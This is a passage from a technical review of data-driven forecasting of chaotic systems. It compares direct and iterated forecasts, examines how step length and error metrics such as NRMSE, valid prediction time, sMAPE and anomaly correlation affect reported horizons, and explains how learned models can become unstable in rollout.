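Plain averaging, which Hamilton and colleagues use, has q = 0, so the direct and iterated errors grow at the same rate and iteration has no advantage. A locally linear model has q = 1, and its direct error grows at twice the Lyapunov exponent. For a quadratic model, the rate is three times the exponent.

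Setting each error equal to the size of the attractor gives the time at which the forecast fails. For the direct forecast this is (ln N)/D Lyapunov times, whatever the degree q of the polynomial. For the iterated forecast it is q + 1 times as long. Abarbanel used N = 48,000 points from the Lorenz system, whose attractor has a dimension D of about 2.06. The direct limit is then 5.2 Lyapunov times, compared with 10.5 for iterated linear fits and 15.7 for quadratic ones. The iterated figures are too high because the law includes only the first one-step error, but the reason for the difference still holds. A smoother, higher-order fit makes much better use of the data when the function is simple, and F stays simple while Fⁿ grows more complicated with n.

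Abarbanel's own experiment agrees with the iterated law. He averaged the errors of local linear and local quadratic models over 1,000 starting points, and the average error grew roughly exponentially, at a rate set by the largest Lyapunov exponent. Data from a chaotic electronic circuit gave the same result. Lillekjendlie and colleagues cite Farmer and Sidorowich, along with Casdagli's *Nonlinear prediction of chaotic time series* (1989), for the general claim that iterated predictors outperform direct ones.

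### Direct forecasts of a mixing system

These laws describe how the error grows while it is small. Berry and Das prove a result about direct forecasts at long lead times (Theorem 7). As in their theorem on iterated forecasts, the model is the best least-squares fit from a finite-dimensional linear family of functions, which must include the constants. The result depends on whether the system is mixing, which means that any function of the present state becomes uncorrelated with any function of the state n steps later as n grows. The Lorenz system is mixing.

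For a mixing system, the theorem states that the root-mean-square error of the direct forecast tends to the standard deviation σ of the signal. The proof rests on a formula for the error of a least-squares fit. Let the family consist of the constants and m functions w₁, …, wₘ with mean zero and variance one, uncorrelated with one another. Then

(direct error at step n)² = σ² − c₁(n)² − … − cₘ(n)²

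where cᵢ(n) is the covariance between wᵢ at the present state and the signal n steps later. Mixing sends each of these covariances to zero. Since there are only finitely many of them, the error rises to σ, and the forecast itself flattens out to the long-run mean.

How quickly this happens depends on how quickly correlations decay. If the signal has mean zero and its present value belongs to the family, the error is at most σ√(1 − r²), where r is the signal's autocorrelation at that lead time. This bound is about 0.44σ when r is 0.9 and 0.87σ when r is 0.5. Berry and Das expect the error of a direct forecast of a mixing system to grow faster than the Lyapunov exponent would suggest, and this is consistent with the scaling laws for local models.

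The theorem is about a fixed family of functions as the lead time increases. A richer family would do better at any given lead time, so the theorem doesn't set a forecast horizon. It does explain the asymmetry between the two methods. The direct method has to fit a function that becomes more intricate with every step, and a fixed family eventually can't approximate it at all. The iterated method fits the same one-step map whatever the lead time, so its fitting error at each step stays the same and only the dynamics enlarge it.

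In their experiment on Lorenz-63, Berry and Das also used the recurrent network and the regression for direct forecasts, with the signal scaled to a standard deviation σ of 1. The direct errors levelled off at about 1 and the iterated errors at about √2, except where rollouts of the recurrent network blew up. At these long lead times, neither forecast contains any information about the true state. The direct error is lower because the direct forecast has become the average state, whose mean squared distance from the truth is σ². The iterated forecast is still a plausible Lorenz trajectory, but it is unrelated to the true one. The difference between two independent signals has variance 2σ², and hence a typical size of √2 σ. Replacing the rollout with the average state once it has lost the true trajectory would also give the lower error.

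Direct forecasts have an advantage when part of the system is regular. For a steady rotation in two angles, which isn't mixing, the theorem implies that a large enough family keeps the direct error arbitrarily small at all lead times. In the experiment, the error stayed around 10⁻⁶. If a system combines a chaotic part with a periodic one, a direct forecast can still predict the periodic part after it has lost the chaotic part. Berry and Das therefore suggest combining the two methods, for instance by iterating a model that advances k steps at a time.

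### Choosing the length of the step

Iterating a k-step model is the same as choosing a longer time step Δt. A rollout to time T needs T/Δt applications of the model, so a longer step introduces fewer errors, but the map is harder to learn. With an exact starting state, the horizon depends on the step only through the product cε, where ε is the one-step error and c = 1/(exp(λΔt) − 1). For short steps, c is about 1/(λΔt), so the horizon depends on ε/Δt, the error made per unit of time. Shortening the step therefore extends the horizon only if ε shrinks faster than Δt.

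A model can easily achieve a one-step error that shrinks only in proportion to Δt without being accurate. A model that returns its input unchanged does so, because the state hardly changes over a short step. So does a model with a slightly wrong rate of change, which in effect solves the wrong differential equation and, with smaller steps, only solves it more precisely. One-step errors for different step lengths can therefore be compared only after dividing each by its Δt.

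The table shows the effect of halving a short step. If errors are independent from step to step, shortening the step reduces the accumulated error as long as the per-step error ε shrinks faster than √Δt.

| One-step error after halving the step | Change in horizon if errors add up (Lyapunov times) | Change if errors are independent (Lyapunov times) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| One half | 0 | +0.35 |
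| One quarter | +0.69 | +1.04 |
| One sixteenth | +2.08 | +2.43 |

For steps longer than a Lyapunov time, the one-step error follows the scaling law for direct forecasts. With a local polynomial of degree q, it grows as exp((q + 1)λΔt), while c falls only as exp(−λΔt). Each Lyapunov time added to the step therefore shortens the horizon by q Lyapunov times.

### Experiments with different steps

Gross also varied the step of his polynomial models. His theory starts from the Taylor series of the true map in powers of Δt:

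x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt f(x) + (Δt²/2) f₂(x) + …

Here f is the right-hand side of the system's equations, and f₂ and the later coefficients come from differentiating f along the trajectory. If f is a polynomial, so are the later coefficients, and their degrees rise from term to term. A model of limited degree reproduces the first few terms exactly and misses the rest, so its one-step error is proportional to the first missing power of Δt. The Lorenz and Halvorsen equations are quadratic, so a degree-M model of either has an error proportional to Δt^M. Halving the step of a fourth-degree model divides the error by 16, which is the case in the last row of the table.

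By the same law, iteration is much more accurate than a direct jump when the whole interval is short. If the fourth-degree model covers ten short steps in one jump, its error is 10⁴ times that of a single step, compared with about ten times if it takes the steps one at a time.

Gross tested the theory on Lorenz-63, the Halvorsen system and two chaotic systems with cubic equations. As the step became shorter, the training error fell with the predicted power of Δt until it reached the accuracy of the simulated data, and forecast horizons lengthened as the error fell. After that, shorter steps only add more errors. For the cubic systems, the error fell faster than Δt only in models of degree three or higher, because lower-degree models cannot represent the equations.

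Gross also used sines and cosines in place of polynomials. These can approximate a polynomial very well but never match it exactly. As the step became shorter, the error at first fell steeply, then only in proportion to the step, so ε/Δt stayed constant. A neural network of fixed size probably behaves the same way, since it too approximates the equations without representing them exactly. This is easy to test on an existing record by training on every second, fifth or tenth sample and checking whether ε/Δt changes. Gross obtained the same scaling from thinned-out data as from new simulations.

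If a model cannot represent the dynamics, as with Gross's linear model of past states, shortening the step does not help, even if the one-step error falls steeply. The simplest such model sets the next state to twice the present state minus the previous one. Its one-step error is proportional to Δt², but its rollout is a straight line, however short the step. In Gross's experiments, adding past states reliably lengthened forecasts only if the model also had nonlinear terms of high enough degree.

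### Pangu-Weather's four networks

Gross's data were almost free of error, and his polynomial models could represent the equations exactly. Weather models have neither advantage. Most advance six hours at a time, according to *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023). *Pangu-Weather* (2022) tested several step lengths for the global model of the same name, which was trained on ERA5. A seven-day forecast takes 168 applications of a one-hour network, 28 of a six-hour network or 7 of a 24-hour network. Accuracy fell fastest with the one-hour step and slowest with the 24-hour step.

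For the one-hour network to match the 24-hour network after a day, its error per step would have to be about 24 times smaller if the errors add directly, or about 5 times smaller if they are independent, even without any growth due to chaos. The result suggests that its error was not that small. One plausible reason is an error floor like the one in Gross's experiments. The atmosphere changes little in an hour, but the imperfections of the network and of ERA5 do not shrink in proportion.

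The developers trained four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. They did not go beyond 24 hours because longer steps made the network much harder to train. To reach a given lead time, they repeatedly take the longest step that fits in the remaining time, a method they call hierarchical temporal aggregation. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, gives the example of a 31-hour forecast, which takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step.

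| Lead time | Steps in hours | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| 24 hours | 24 | 1 |
| 31 hours | 24 + 6 + 1 | 3 |
| 42 hours | 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 | 4 |
| 48 hours | 24 + 24 | 2 |
| 7 days | 7 × 24 | 7 |

*Development of a Data-driven weather forecasting system over India with Pangu-Weather architecture* (2025) uses the same scheme in a regional system, with networks for 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours. A 36-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step and one 12-hour step, compared with six steps using the six-hour network alone.

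Under this scheme, the 42-hour and 48-hour forecasts come from different chains of networks, so the 48-hour forecast does not continue the 42-hour one and takes fewer steps to produce. *Improving Typhoon Predictions by Integrating Data-Driven Machine Learning Models with Physics Models* (2024) compared five-day Pangu-Weather forecasts with ERA5 every six hours. The correlation stayed above 0.99 but rose briefly about every 24 hours, which the study attributes to the changing number of steps. The daily weather cycle might also contribute. If the study's explanation is right, the extra steps caused the dips between peaks by adding error beyond what chaos had already produced.

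## Measuring rollout error against the true trajectory

Whether a rollout stays accurate for five Lyapunov times depends on how one measures its distance from the true trajectory and how much error one accepts. Published definitions differ on both, enough to change the result for the same model by a Lyapunov time.

### Normalised error and valid prediction time

The usual measure of the error at a single time is the normalised root-mean-square error, or NRMSE. It divides the error in each of the d variables by that variable's standard deviation σᵢ and takes the root mean square:

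NRMSE(t) = √( (1/d) Σᵢ ((x̂ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t))/σᵢ)² )

An NRMSE of 0.1 means that the error is about a tenth of the system's normal variation. The valid prediction time (VPT) is the time for which the NRMSE stays at or below a threshold η, converted to Lyapunov times:

VPT = λ₁ · max{ T : NRMSE(t) ≤ η for all t ≤ T }

The condition has to hold at all earlier times because a rollout that has diverged from the true trajectory can pass close to it again. *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (Schötz, White and colleagues, 2024) attributes such returns to chance and does not count them.

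Papers normalise the error in different ways. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, divide the length of the error vector by a single number, the root-mean-square distance of the state from its mean, so variables with a wide range count for more. *Robust Optimization and Validation of Echo State Networks for learning chaotic dynamics* (2021) divides by the root-mean-square size of the state without subtracting the mean. Adding a constant to all the data changes this score, although the forecasting problem is the same. In Lorenz-63, where z averages about 23.5, not subtracting the mean makes the denominator 1.9 times as large and adds about 0.6 Lyapunov times to the valid time.

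The standard deviation also depends on which data it is computed from. In *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, Gilpin (2023) computes it from the whole training record, which gives one constant per system. Schötz and colleagues compute it from the test window, so forecasts are held to a stricter standard when the system varies less during that window.

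### What the threshold does to the result

While the error grows exponentially, it needs ln(η₂/η₁) Lyapunov times to get from one threshold to another. Schötz and Boers use this to convert between published results:

VPT(η₂) ≈ VPT(η₁) + ln(η₂/η₁)

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore adds about 0.51 Lyapunov times. Nayanananda and Xie report forecast lengths at both thresholds for 61 training set-ups. On average, the higher threshold added 0.45 Lyapunov times on Lorenz-63, 0.50 on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and 0.58 on Lorenz-96, so the rule works well even for forecasts that last only a few Lyapunov times. The change matters more for shorter forecasts. It raised the measured forecast length of the Lorenz-96 models from about 1.4 to about 1.95 Lyapunov times, an apparent improvement of 40%, but would add less than 2% to a forecast that lasted 30 Lyapunov times.

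Some groups set an error limit for each variable and measure the time until any variable exceeds its limit. *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks* (2020) allows about 15% of the attractor's extent in each direction. For Lorenz-63, this means errors of 5.8, 8.0 and 6.9 in x, y and z, or between 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations. *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* (2025) allows one full standard deviation. The table converts these conventions to a common scale for a system with three variables. Per-variable limits correspond to a range on this scale because the errors in the other two variables can be small or large when the first variable exceeds its limit.

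| Convention | Limit | Approximate gain over NRMSE 0.3, in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|
| Nayanananda and Xie | NRMSE 0.3 | 0 |
| Schötz and colleagues | normalised error 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Heidenreich and colleagues; Schötz and Boers | normalised error 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations* | 15% of the extent, each variable | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* | one standard deviation, each variable | 0.7 to 1.2 |

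The conversion assumes exponential growth up to the limit. Errors of nearly one standard deviation grow more slowly, so the last two gains may be larger in practice.

Two papers that both use a threshold of 0.3 may still measure error differently. The formula in *Watch your neighbors* (2026) squares the error's length, possibly because of a misprint. Applied literally to three variables, it would allow an NRMSE of up to 0.42 and add a third of a Lyapunov time to the measured prediction time.

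### Scores that average over the forecast

Other scores combine the errors at all times up to t. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, compares the length of the error at each step with the lengths of the predicted and true states:

sMAPE(t) = (200/t) Σₛ |x̂ₛ − xₛ| / (|x̂ₛ| + |xₛ|)

where s runs over the first t steps. The score is 0 for a perfect forecast and approaches 200 for one that blows up. Gilpin used it to compare 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems, and defined the prediction time as the latest time at which the score was below 50. For the best model this averaged 13.9 ± 2.8 Lyapunov times. An alternative definition, the first doubling of the accumulated error, gave 15 ± 5.3.

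Neither number is comparable with a valid prediction time, because a running average rises slowly after the forecast fails. Suppose a forecast is almost perfect until time T, after which the terms in the sum average 100. The score at a later time t is 100(t − T)/t, which does not reach 50 until t = 2T. The score also depends on where the data lie relative to zero. Adding a large constant to every variable increases the denominators and leaves the errors unchanged, so a useless forecast's score can stay below 50 indefinitely. If the data have a mean of zero, a forecast of the mean state scores 200, the same as a forecast that blows up. These defects matter less for ranking models, since Gilpin found that most other pointwise measures put the models in nearly the same order.

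Schötz and colleagues designed the cumulative maximum error to avoid both the arbitrary threshold and the dependence on a constant offset. It caps the normalised error at 1, replaces it at each time by the largest value so far, and averages the result over the test window. A missing prediction counts as 1. If the error grows exponentially and reaches 1 after T₁ Lyapunov times, the score over a window of S Lyapunov times is approximately

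1 − (T₁ − 1)/S

A forecast with T₁ = 6 scores 0.67 over 15 Lyapunov times and 0.83 over 30, so scores from test windows of different lengths are not comparable.

### Saturation and the reward for blurring

Rollout error saturates once the forecast no longer tracks the true trajectory. *Estimating initial conditions for dynamical systems with incomplete information* (2021) accordingly defines a system's predictability horizon as the average number of steps until the separation exceeds the distance between two random points on the attractor.

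The two levels that Berry and Das found on Lorenz-63, √2 for rollouts and 1 for forecasts of the average state, are special cases of a more general formula. Let the forecast of one variable have the correct mean, a standard deviation of s times the true one, and a correlation ρ with the truth. Then

NRMSE² = 1 + s² − 2ρs

A sharp forecast, one with realistic variability, has s = 1 and an NRMSE of √(2(1 − ρ)), which rises to √2 as the correlation falls to zero. A constant forecast of the mean has s = 0. These NRMSE values are root-mean-square averages over many starts. The error of a single rollout keeps fluctuating even after it no longer tracks the true trajectory, and averaging the NRMSE instead of its square gives a slightly lower plateau.

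Between these extremes, the NRMSE is lowest at s = ρ, where it equals √(1 − ρ²). The forecast with the lowest squared error therefore departs less from the mean as the correlation falls.

| Correlation with the truth | NRMSE of a sharp forecast | NRMSE of the best damped forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

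A sharp forecast whose correlation with the true state is below 0.5 scores worse than the constant mean, even though it still contains information about that state. Training or choosing a model for its squared error at long lead times therefore favors weak, smooth fields that never occur in the real system. This effect almost disappears at a threshold of 0.3, where the two columns hardly differ. In this respect, valid prediction time is a safer measure than the average squared error over a long forecast.

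Weather forecasters often use the anomaly correlation (ACC) alongside the squared error. With f for the forecast, o for the verifying analysis and c for the climate average at that place and time of year, it is

ACC = Σ (f − c)(o − c) / √( Σ (f − c)² · Σ (o − c)² )

where the sums run over all grid points, weighted by area. The usual limit of useful skill, 0.6, corresponds to an NRMSE of 0.89 for a sharp forecast, so it is far more lenient than the thresholds for small chaotic systems. Multiplying all the forecast anomalies by the same factor does not affect the ACC. Removing only the unpredictable details does. Suppose a fraction r of the variance is perfectly predictable and the rest is pure chance. A sharp forecast with invented details has an ACC of r, and a smooth one without them has an ACC of √r. The sharp forecast drops to 0.6 when r is 0.6, but the smooth one lasts until r is 0.36.

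To detect smoothing, one can split the error by spatial scale. A Fourier transform writes each field as a sum of waves with amplitudes xₖ, where a large wavenumber k means a short wave, and the mean squared error is the sum of the errors at each k. A convenient ratio is

R(k) = ⟨|x̂ₖ − xₖ|²⟩ / (2⟨|xₖ|²⟩)

with angle brackets for an average over many forecasts. It starts near 0 and reaches 1 when a sharp forecast has lost scale k completely. If the model has smoothed that scale away, R(k) is one half, and the forecast's own variance at that scale is close to zero. A single overall number conceals such losses because large scales usually hold most of the variance. If the short waves hold 2% of the variance and a sharp forecast gets all of them wrong, the overall NRMSE is √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, which still counts as valid at a threshold of 0.3.

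### The shape of a real error curve

On a logarithmic scale, real error curves follow a straight line with a slope equal to the Lyapunov exponent only in the middle, if at all. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* (Kennel, Abarbanel and Sidorowich, 1994) describes the typical curve for a system with few variables. Its slope starts out greater than the exponent, then the curve straightens and finally levels off slowly towards saturation.

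The steep start reflects the finite-time exponents, whose average over the attractor is higher than the long-run exponent and falls toward it as the window lengthens. Nayanananda and Xie followed 20 trajectories of Lorenz-63 and computed the largest possible stretching of a small error. Its logarithm averaged 2.17 after one Lyapunov time, where the long-run exponent alone would give 1, and 3.14 after two. The second Lyapunov time therefore added 0.97, almost exactly the long-run rate. The length of the straight section depends on the initial error. If that error is large, it saturates right after the steep start, so a forecaster who sees no exponential growth can't conclude that the system isn't chaotic.

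Kennel and colleagues turned this description into a quantitative prediction:

1. For each of many starting states, compute all the finite-time exponents over L steps.
2. Convert them to growth factors and average these over the directions. This gives the growth of an error that is equally likely to point in any direction.
3. Cap the result at R, the typical distance between two random points of the attractor divided by the typical initial error.
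4. Average the logarithm of the capped factor over all the starting states, and repeat for every L.

The order of the last two steps is essential. Errors grow much faster from some starting points than from others, so the fastest-growing forecasts saturate while the average error is still small, and the average curve begins to bend early. The few starting points that remain predictable for exceptionally long determine the curve's tail.

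The first test used iterated forecasts from a kernel regression, which averages what followed similar states in the past. For the Ikeda map, a chaotic map of the plane, the error grew exponentially for about ten steps and then levelled off. For a three-variable atmospheric model by Lorenz (not Lorenz-63), the error curve had no recognisable exponential section. With R adjusted to fit, the predicted curve matched the error in both systems. A stricter test used the true equations instead of the learned model, starting from slightly perturbed states, with R calculated in advance. The predicted and measured curves again agreed for several sizes of perturbation.

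The method failed for Kennel and colleagues' most accurate learned model, a local quadratic fit to clean data. The model's error rose more steeply at first than any choice of R allowed. They gave two reasons. An accurate model stays close to the attractor, so its errors already point mostly in the growing directions, and it adds a new error at every step, which the calculation leaves out. When they added random noise to the starting state, the predicted and measured errors agreed again. Their method predicts the effect of an initial error very well, but predicting the error of an accurate model with an exact start still requires the full recursion, with a new error at each step.

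Meteorologists have often fitted a simpler law that Lorenz proposed for the average error E:

dE/dt = αE(1 − E/E∞)

Here α is the growth rate of small errors and E∞ is the saturation level. The same α has to describe both the early growth and the approach to saturation, but the early slope depends on the average of the finite-time exponents and the approach to saturation depends on their spread. Kennel and colleagues conclude that fitting the later part of the curve does not reliably give the growth rate of small errors.

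### Why some starts are easier than others

Not all chaotic systems have the wide spread of finite-time exponents seen on the Lorenz attractor. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) that Nayanananda and Xie measured for four systems.

| System | Half a Lyapunov time | One Lyapunov time | Two Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
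| Rössler (3 variables) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Lorenz-96, 40 variables | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, L = 22 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Over half a Lyapunov time, the fastest-growing small error in Lorenz-63 typically grows about fourfold, but the factor is 1.4 for a starting state where growth is one standard deviation below the mean and 12 for one where it is one standard deviation above. For Lorenz-96 the range is only 4.3 to 6.0. Multiplying the error by e shortens the forecast horizon by one Lyapunov time, so the variation between starting states alone moves the horizon by about 1.1 Lyapunov times either way in Lorenz-63 and by less than 0.2 in Lorenz-96. A few test forecasts may be enough to rank two models on Lorenz-96 but not on Lorenz-63.

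These exponents describe the direction that stretches most. Nayanananda and Xie also followed errors in random directions on Lorenz-63. The average growth rate fell from 2.47 to 1.09 per time unit, and 32% of the errors did not grow over half a Lyapunov time. The coefficient of variation rose to 1.87, but much of that variation comes from the random choice of direction rather than from differences between places on the attractor.

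Smith (1994), in *Local optimal prediction*, mapped the time a small error takes to double across the Lorenz attractor and found bands of values ranging from under one time unit to over eight. A forecaster could therefore assign a different confidence to each forecast, depending on where it starts. But slow error growth at first does not guarantee slow growth later. In Nayanananda and Xie's data, the growth rate over half a Lyapunov time had a correlation of only 0.26 with the rate over two Lyapunov times from the same state. The tenth of states with the slowest growth over the short window had an average rate of 0.29 over that window and 1.05 over the long one.

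Smith also constructed maps for which the Lyapunov exponent is a misleading guide to how long forecasts last. The ordinary baker's map doubles small errors at every step, everywhere. In one of Smith's variants, errors grow by only 3% per step in 31 out of every 32 states and by a factor of about four billion in the rest. The variant has the larger exponent, 1.04 doublings per step compared with 1. Yet an initial error of 0.001 ruins a forecast of the baker's map after ten steps, while half of the variant's forecasts avoid the high-growth states for about 22 steps, by which time the error has only doubled.

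### Averaging over starts and reaching the end of the test

Since the horizon varies so much, a single forecast is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. The best Lorenz-63 forecast that Schötz and Boers show lasted 42.6 Lyapunov times, but 90% of the runs with the same settings lasted between 33.0 and 39.0. *Variability of echo state network prediction horizon for partially observed dynamical systems* (2023) recommends reporting the distribution over many starting points on the attractor. Heidenreich and colleagues average over 100 random starting points. Nayanananda and Xie use 50 test windows for each of five separately trained copies of a model. The "±" in their results is the spread between the copies, not between starting points.

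The order of averaging matters too. One can compute a valid time for each start and average these times, or average the error curves and find when the mean curve crosses the threshold. Suppose half of the forecasts fail after 3 Lyapunov times and half after 7. The mean valid time is 5, but the average error reaches the threshold of 0.3 at 3.7, when the early failures have an error of 0.6 and the other forecasts are still almost perfect. *Watch your neighbors* computes a valid time for each start and uses the averaged curve only for plots. Averaging the logarithm of the error would give 5 in this example. Kennel and colleagues found that it also produces much smoother curves, because a few very bad forecasts dominate an ordinary average.

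A forecast may also still be accurate when the test data end. In that case, Schötz and colleagues set the valid time to the length of the test window. This is a lower limit on the true valid time, so the mean is too low, and several good models can tie at the maximum. The median is unaffected as long as fewer than half of the forecasts reach the end of the window. No forecasts reached the end in Nayanananda and Xie's study, which used windows of 15 Lyapunov times.

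Finally, the result depends on the starting state. Schötz and colleagues give the model the exact state even when the training data are noisy. Otherwise the random error in the last observation would grow along with the model's own errors, and the score would depend partly on chance.

### How true the true trajectory is

For systems with known equations, the "true" trajectory comes from a numerical solver. Chaos amplifies both the solver's rounding errors and the truncation errors from its finite steps. Schötz and Boers measured how long solutions of Lorenz-63 agree when only the precision differs. A 32-bit and a 64-bit solution were half a standard deviation apart after 12.0 Lyapunov times, and a 64-bit and a 512-bit solution after 32.1. Even with a 512-bit solver, rounding the initial state to 64 bits limited agreement to 34.7 Lyapunov times.

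Beyond such limits, a model can agree with the reference and still be wrong about the equations. One step of the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver turns the Lorenz state into a polynomial of degree 8 in the three variables. Schötz and Boers fitted polynomials of that degree to 512-bit data recorded at every solver step, and the rollouts followed the reference for more than 322 Lyapunov times because the fit had reproduced the solver's map, including its truncation error. For a fairer test, they used a Taylor-series integrator with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶⁰ as the reference and rounded the training data and the starting state to 64 bits. The learned model then followed the reference for 35.6 Lyapunov times, and the integrator itself, started from the same rounded state, followed it for 35.8.

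*Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (Qin and Liao, 2017) recommends checking a reference by computing it again with both smaller truncation and smaller rounding errors. If only the number of digits changed, the two solutions would share the same truncation error and could agree even after both had left the true trajectory. The difference r between the solutions estimates the error of the coarser one. If a model differs from the coarser solution by e, its true error lies between e − r and e + r. A reasonable rule is to trust valid times at a threshold of 0.3 only while r is below about 0.01. By the conversion rule for thresholds, the error of the 64-bit solution of Lorenz-63 passes 0.01 at about 28 Lyapunov times, which is about 3.9 Lyapunov times before it reaches 0.5. Double precision is therefore ample for a model that fails after five or ten Lyapunov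 times.

A known property of the exact solution can provide another check. *On the risks of using double precision in numerical simulations* (2019) describes a spatially extended chaotic system whose exact solution remains symmetric in space. The double-precision solution lost this symmetry at about time 580, when it also stopped being reliable. A solution computed with 105 digits was reliable beyond time 4,500. Long-run averages are less sensitive to rounding errors. *Clean Numerical Simulation* (2016) found that these errors had little influence on statistics that had become steady, but distorted statistics while the system was still changing from one regime to another.

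No such refinement is possible for the atmosphere. A reanalysis such as ERA5 repeatedly corrects its state with new observations, so the sequence of states is not an exact trajectory of any model. If the forecast and reanalysis errors are independent, the square of the measured error is the sum of their squares. With a reanalysis error of 0.1 standard deviations, a measured error of 0.30 means a true error of 0.28, but a measured error of 0.12 means a true error of only 0.07. At short lead times, the errors are not independent. A forecast that starts from ERA5 has a measured error of zero at the start, even if that state is wrong, and shares some of the reanalysis's errors for a while. Comparing the forecast with observations that the reanalysis did not use, or with a different centre's analysis, gives a more independent estimate of the error in the first day or two.

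## Instability that comes from the learned model

A learned model's errors can grow faster than they would from the system's chaos alone. They can also keep growing past saturation until the rollout leaves the range of physical states. This blow-up comes from the learned model, because the true system's states stay bounded.

Extra growth in the recursion eₙ₊₁ ≈ Ĵ(xₙ)eₙ + dₙ₊₁ can come from a model Jacobian Ĵ that stretches errors more than the true one does, or from one-step errors d that become larger during the rollout. Starting two rollouts of the same model from almost identical states isolates the effect of the Jacobian. The rate at which they separate is the model's Lyapunov exponent, and any excess over the true exponent comes from the model. To measure the total effect, one can perturb an accurate solver at every step by an error as large as the model's one-step error. If the model's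 rollout error grows faster than the perturbed solver's, the system's chaos does not explain all of the growth.

### Spurious exponents and the stability gap

Training data from the attractor leave open what the one-step map does right beside it. The logistic map shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose a model predicts the next value from the present value x and the previous value p, and training has produced

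F̂(x, p) = 4x(1 − x) + a(x − 4p(1 − p))

with some number a. In the training data x always equals 4p(1 − p), so the second term vanishes and the one-step error is zero whatever the value of a. In a rollout, a rounding error can make x miss 4p(1 − p) by a small amount r. The next value then misses by exactly ar, the one after by a²r, and so on. If a is 0.5, the deviation soon dies out. If a is 3, a deviation of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1 after 34 steps, whereas the chaos of the logistic map, which on average doubles errors at each step, would need 53.

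This model has two Lyapunov exponents, ln 2 and ln |a|, while the logistic map has only the first. Researchers call the extra exponent spurious. It can cause problems even when it is smaller than the true one. With a = 1.5, the model's largest exponent is still the correct ln 2, but r grows by half at every step and never saturates.

Berry and Das treat the general case. The internal vector in their models usually holds many more numbers than the true system has variables. A model that tracks 30 numbers has 30 Lyapunov exponents. If it reproduces the three-variable Lorenz system perfectly on the attractor, the first part of their Theorem 3 guarantees that three of the 30 are the true ones. The other 27 are spurious and depend on how the learned function continues beside the attractor. Berry and Das define

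stability gap = inf λ₁(w) − λ₁

where λ₁ is the true system's largest exponent, λ₁(w) is the model's, and the infimum (the greatest lower bound) runs over all smooth functions w that are correct on the attractor. The gap is never negative, since the true exponents are always among the model's. In the logistic example it is zero, because every a between −2 and 2 gives a largest exponent of ln 2.

By the second part of the theorem, any function close enough to w in both its values and its slopes has a largest exponent at most slightly above λ₁(w). A stable model therefore tolerates small training errors, provided that its slopes are accurate as well as its predictions. The third part gives an upper bound:

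stability gap ≤ average over the attractor of ln(1 + (1 + C)κ)

The bound assumes that the update rule for the internal vector does not itself amplify errors. It also assumes that some continuous map moves every internal vector near the attractor's image onto that image and leaves vectors already on the image unchanged. The number κ is the largest factor by which this map stretches small distances from the image. C compares the effect of a small displacement of the true state on the measurement with its effect on the internal vector.

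For a list of Q past measurements and the favourable value κ = 1, the bound becomes ln(2 + 2/Q + C₂QΔt) per step, where C₂ depends only on the true system. This is always more than ln 2, or 0.69. With a step of 0.01 time units, the model's exponent could therefore exceed the Lorenz system's 0.906 by more than 69 per time unit, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. It also applies only to the best possible continuation. Training selects a function for its fit to the data, and Berry and Das note that this does not guarantee the stability that the theorem shows is possible.

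### Drift away from the training data

Spurious exponents describe tiny displacements from the attractor. Further out, the model's one-step error is also likely to be larger, because no training pair lies nearby, and a larger error moves the next input further out. In the simplest case, the one-step error is ε at the true state and ε + b·e at a predicted state a distance e away. The growth factor per step then increases from L to L + b, the same kind of extra term as in Gross's theory. For Lorenz-63 with a step of 0.01, L is 1.0091, so b = 0.0091 doubles the exponential growth rate. In the earlier worked example, this would cut the horizon from 7.9 to 4.3 Lyapunov times, although the one-step error increases by less than one per cent of the distance from the true state.

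*A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models* (Biswas, 2026) measures how five architectures introduce and amplify errors after the same training on single steps. Three predict the next state directly: a feedforward network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a temporal convolutional network, which reads a window of past states. The other two learn a rate of change and integrate it over the step, one with an adaptive solver (a neural ODE) and one with three fixed substeps. For this analysis, Biswas used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with L = 22 and Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid under a sinusoidal force. An autoencoder compressed each field to 32 or 256 numbers, and the networks forecast the compressed state.

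Biswas evaluated the local Jacobian in the table at true states and summarised it by its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. To measure how a perturbation grows in rollout, Biswas compared the model's rollouts from a starting state with and without the perturbation. The last two columns give the mean squared error on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

| Architecture | Spectral radius | One-step error | Growth in rollout | Early error | Error over whole rollout |
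|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | above 1 | medium | large | 0.054 | 0.445 |
| LSTM | below 1 | high | large | 0.061 | 0.552 |
| Temporal convolutional | near 1 | high | medium | 0.072 | 0.903 |
| Neural ODE | near 1 | low | small | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| Fixed substeps | near 1 | low | small | 0.054 | 0.194 |

The early errors were similar, but over the whole rollout the worst model's error was more than four times the best one's. The rollouts lasted only 30 time units, or 1.7 Lyapunov times. The two integrating models still ranked above the others when Biswas tuned each architecture separately instead of matching their parameter counts.

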